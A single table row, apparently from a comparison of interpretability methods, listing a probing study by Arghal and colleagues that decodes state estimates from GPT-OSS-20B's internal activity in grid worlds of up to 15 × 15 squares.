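| Probes (Arghal and colleagues) | Labelled true states and the rules of movement | Its internal activity | Yes, as decoded estimates | GPT-OSS-20B in grids of up to 15 × 15 squares |
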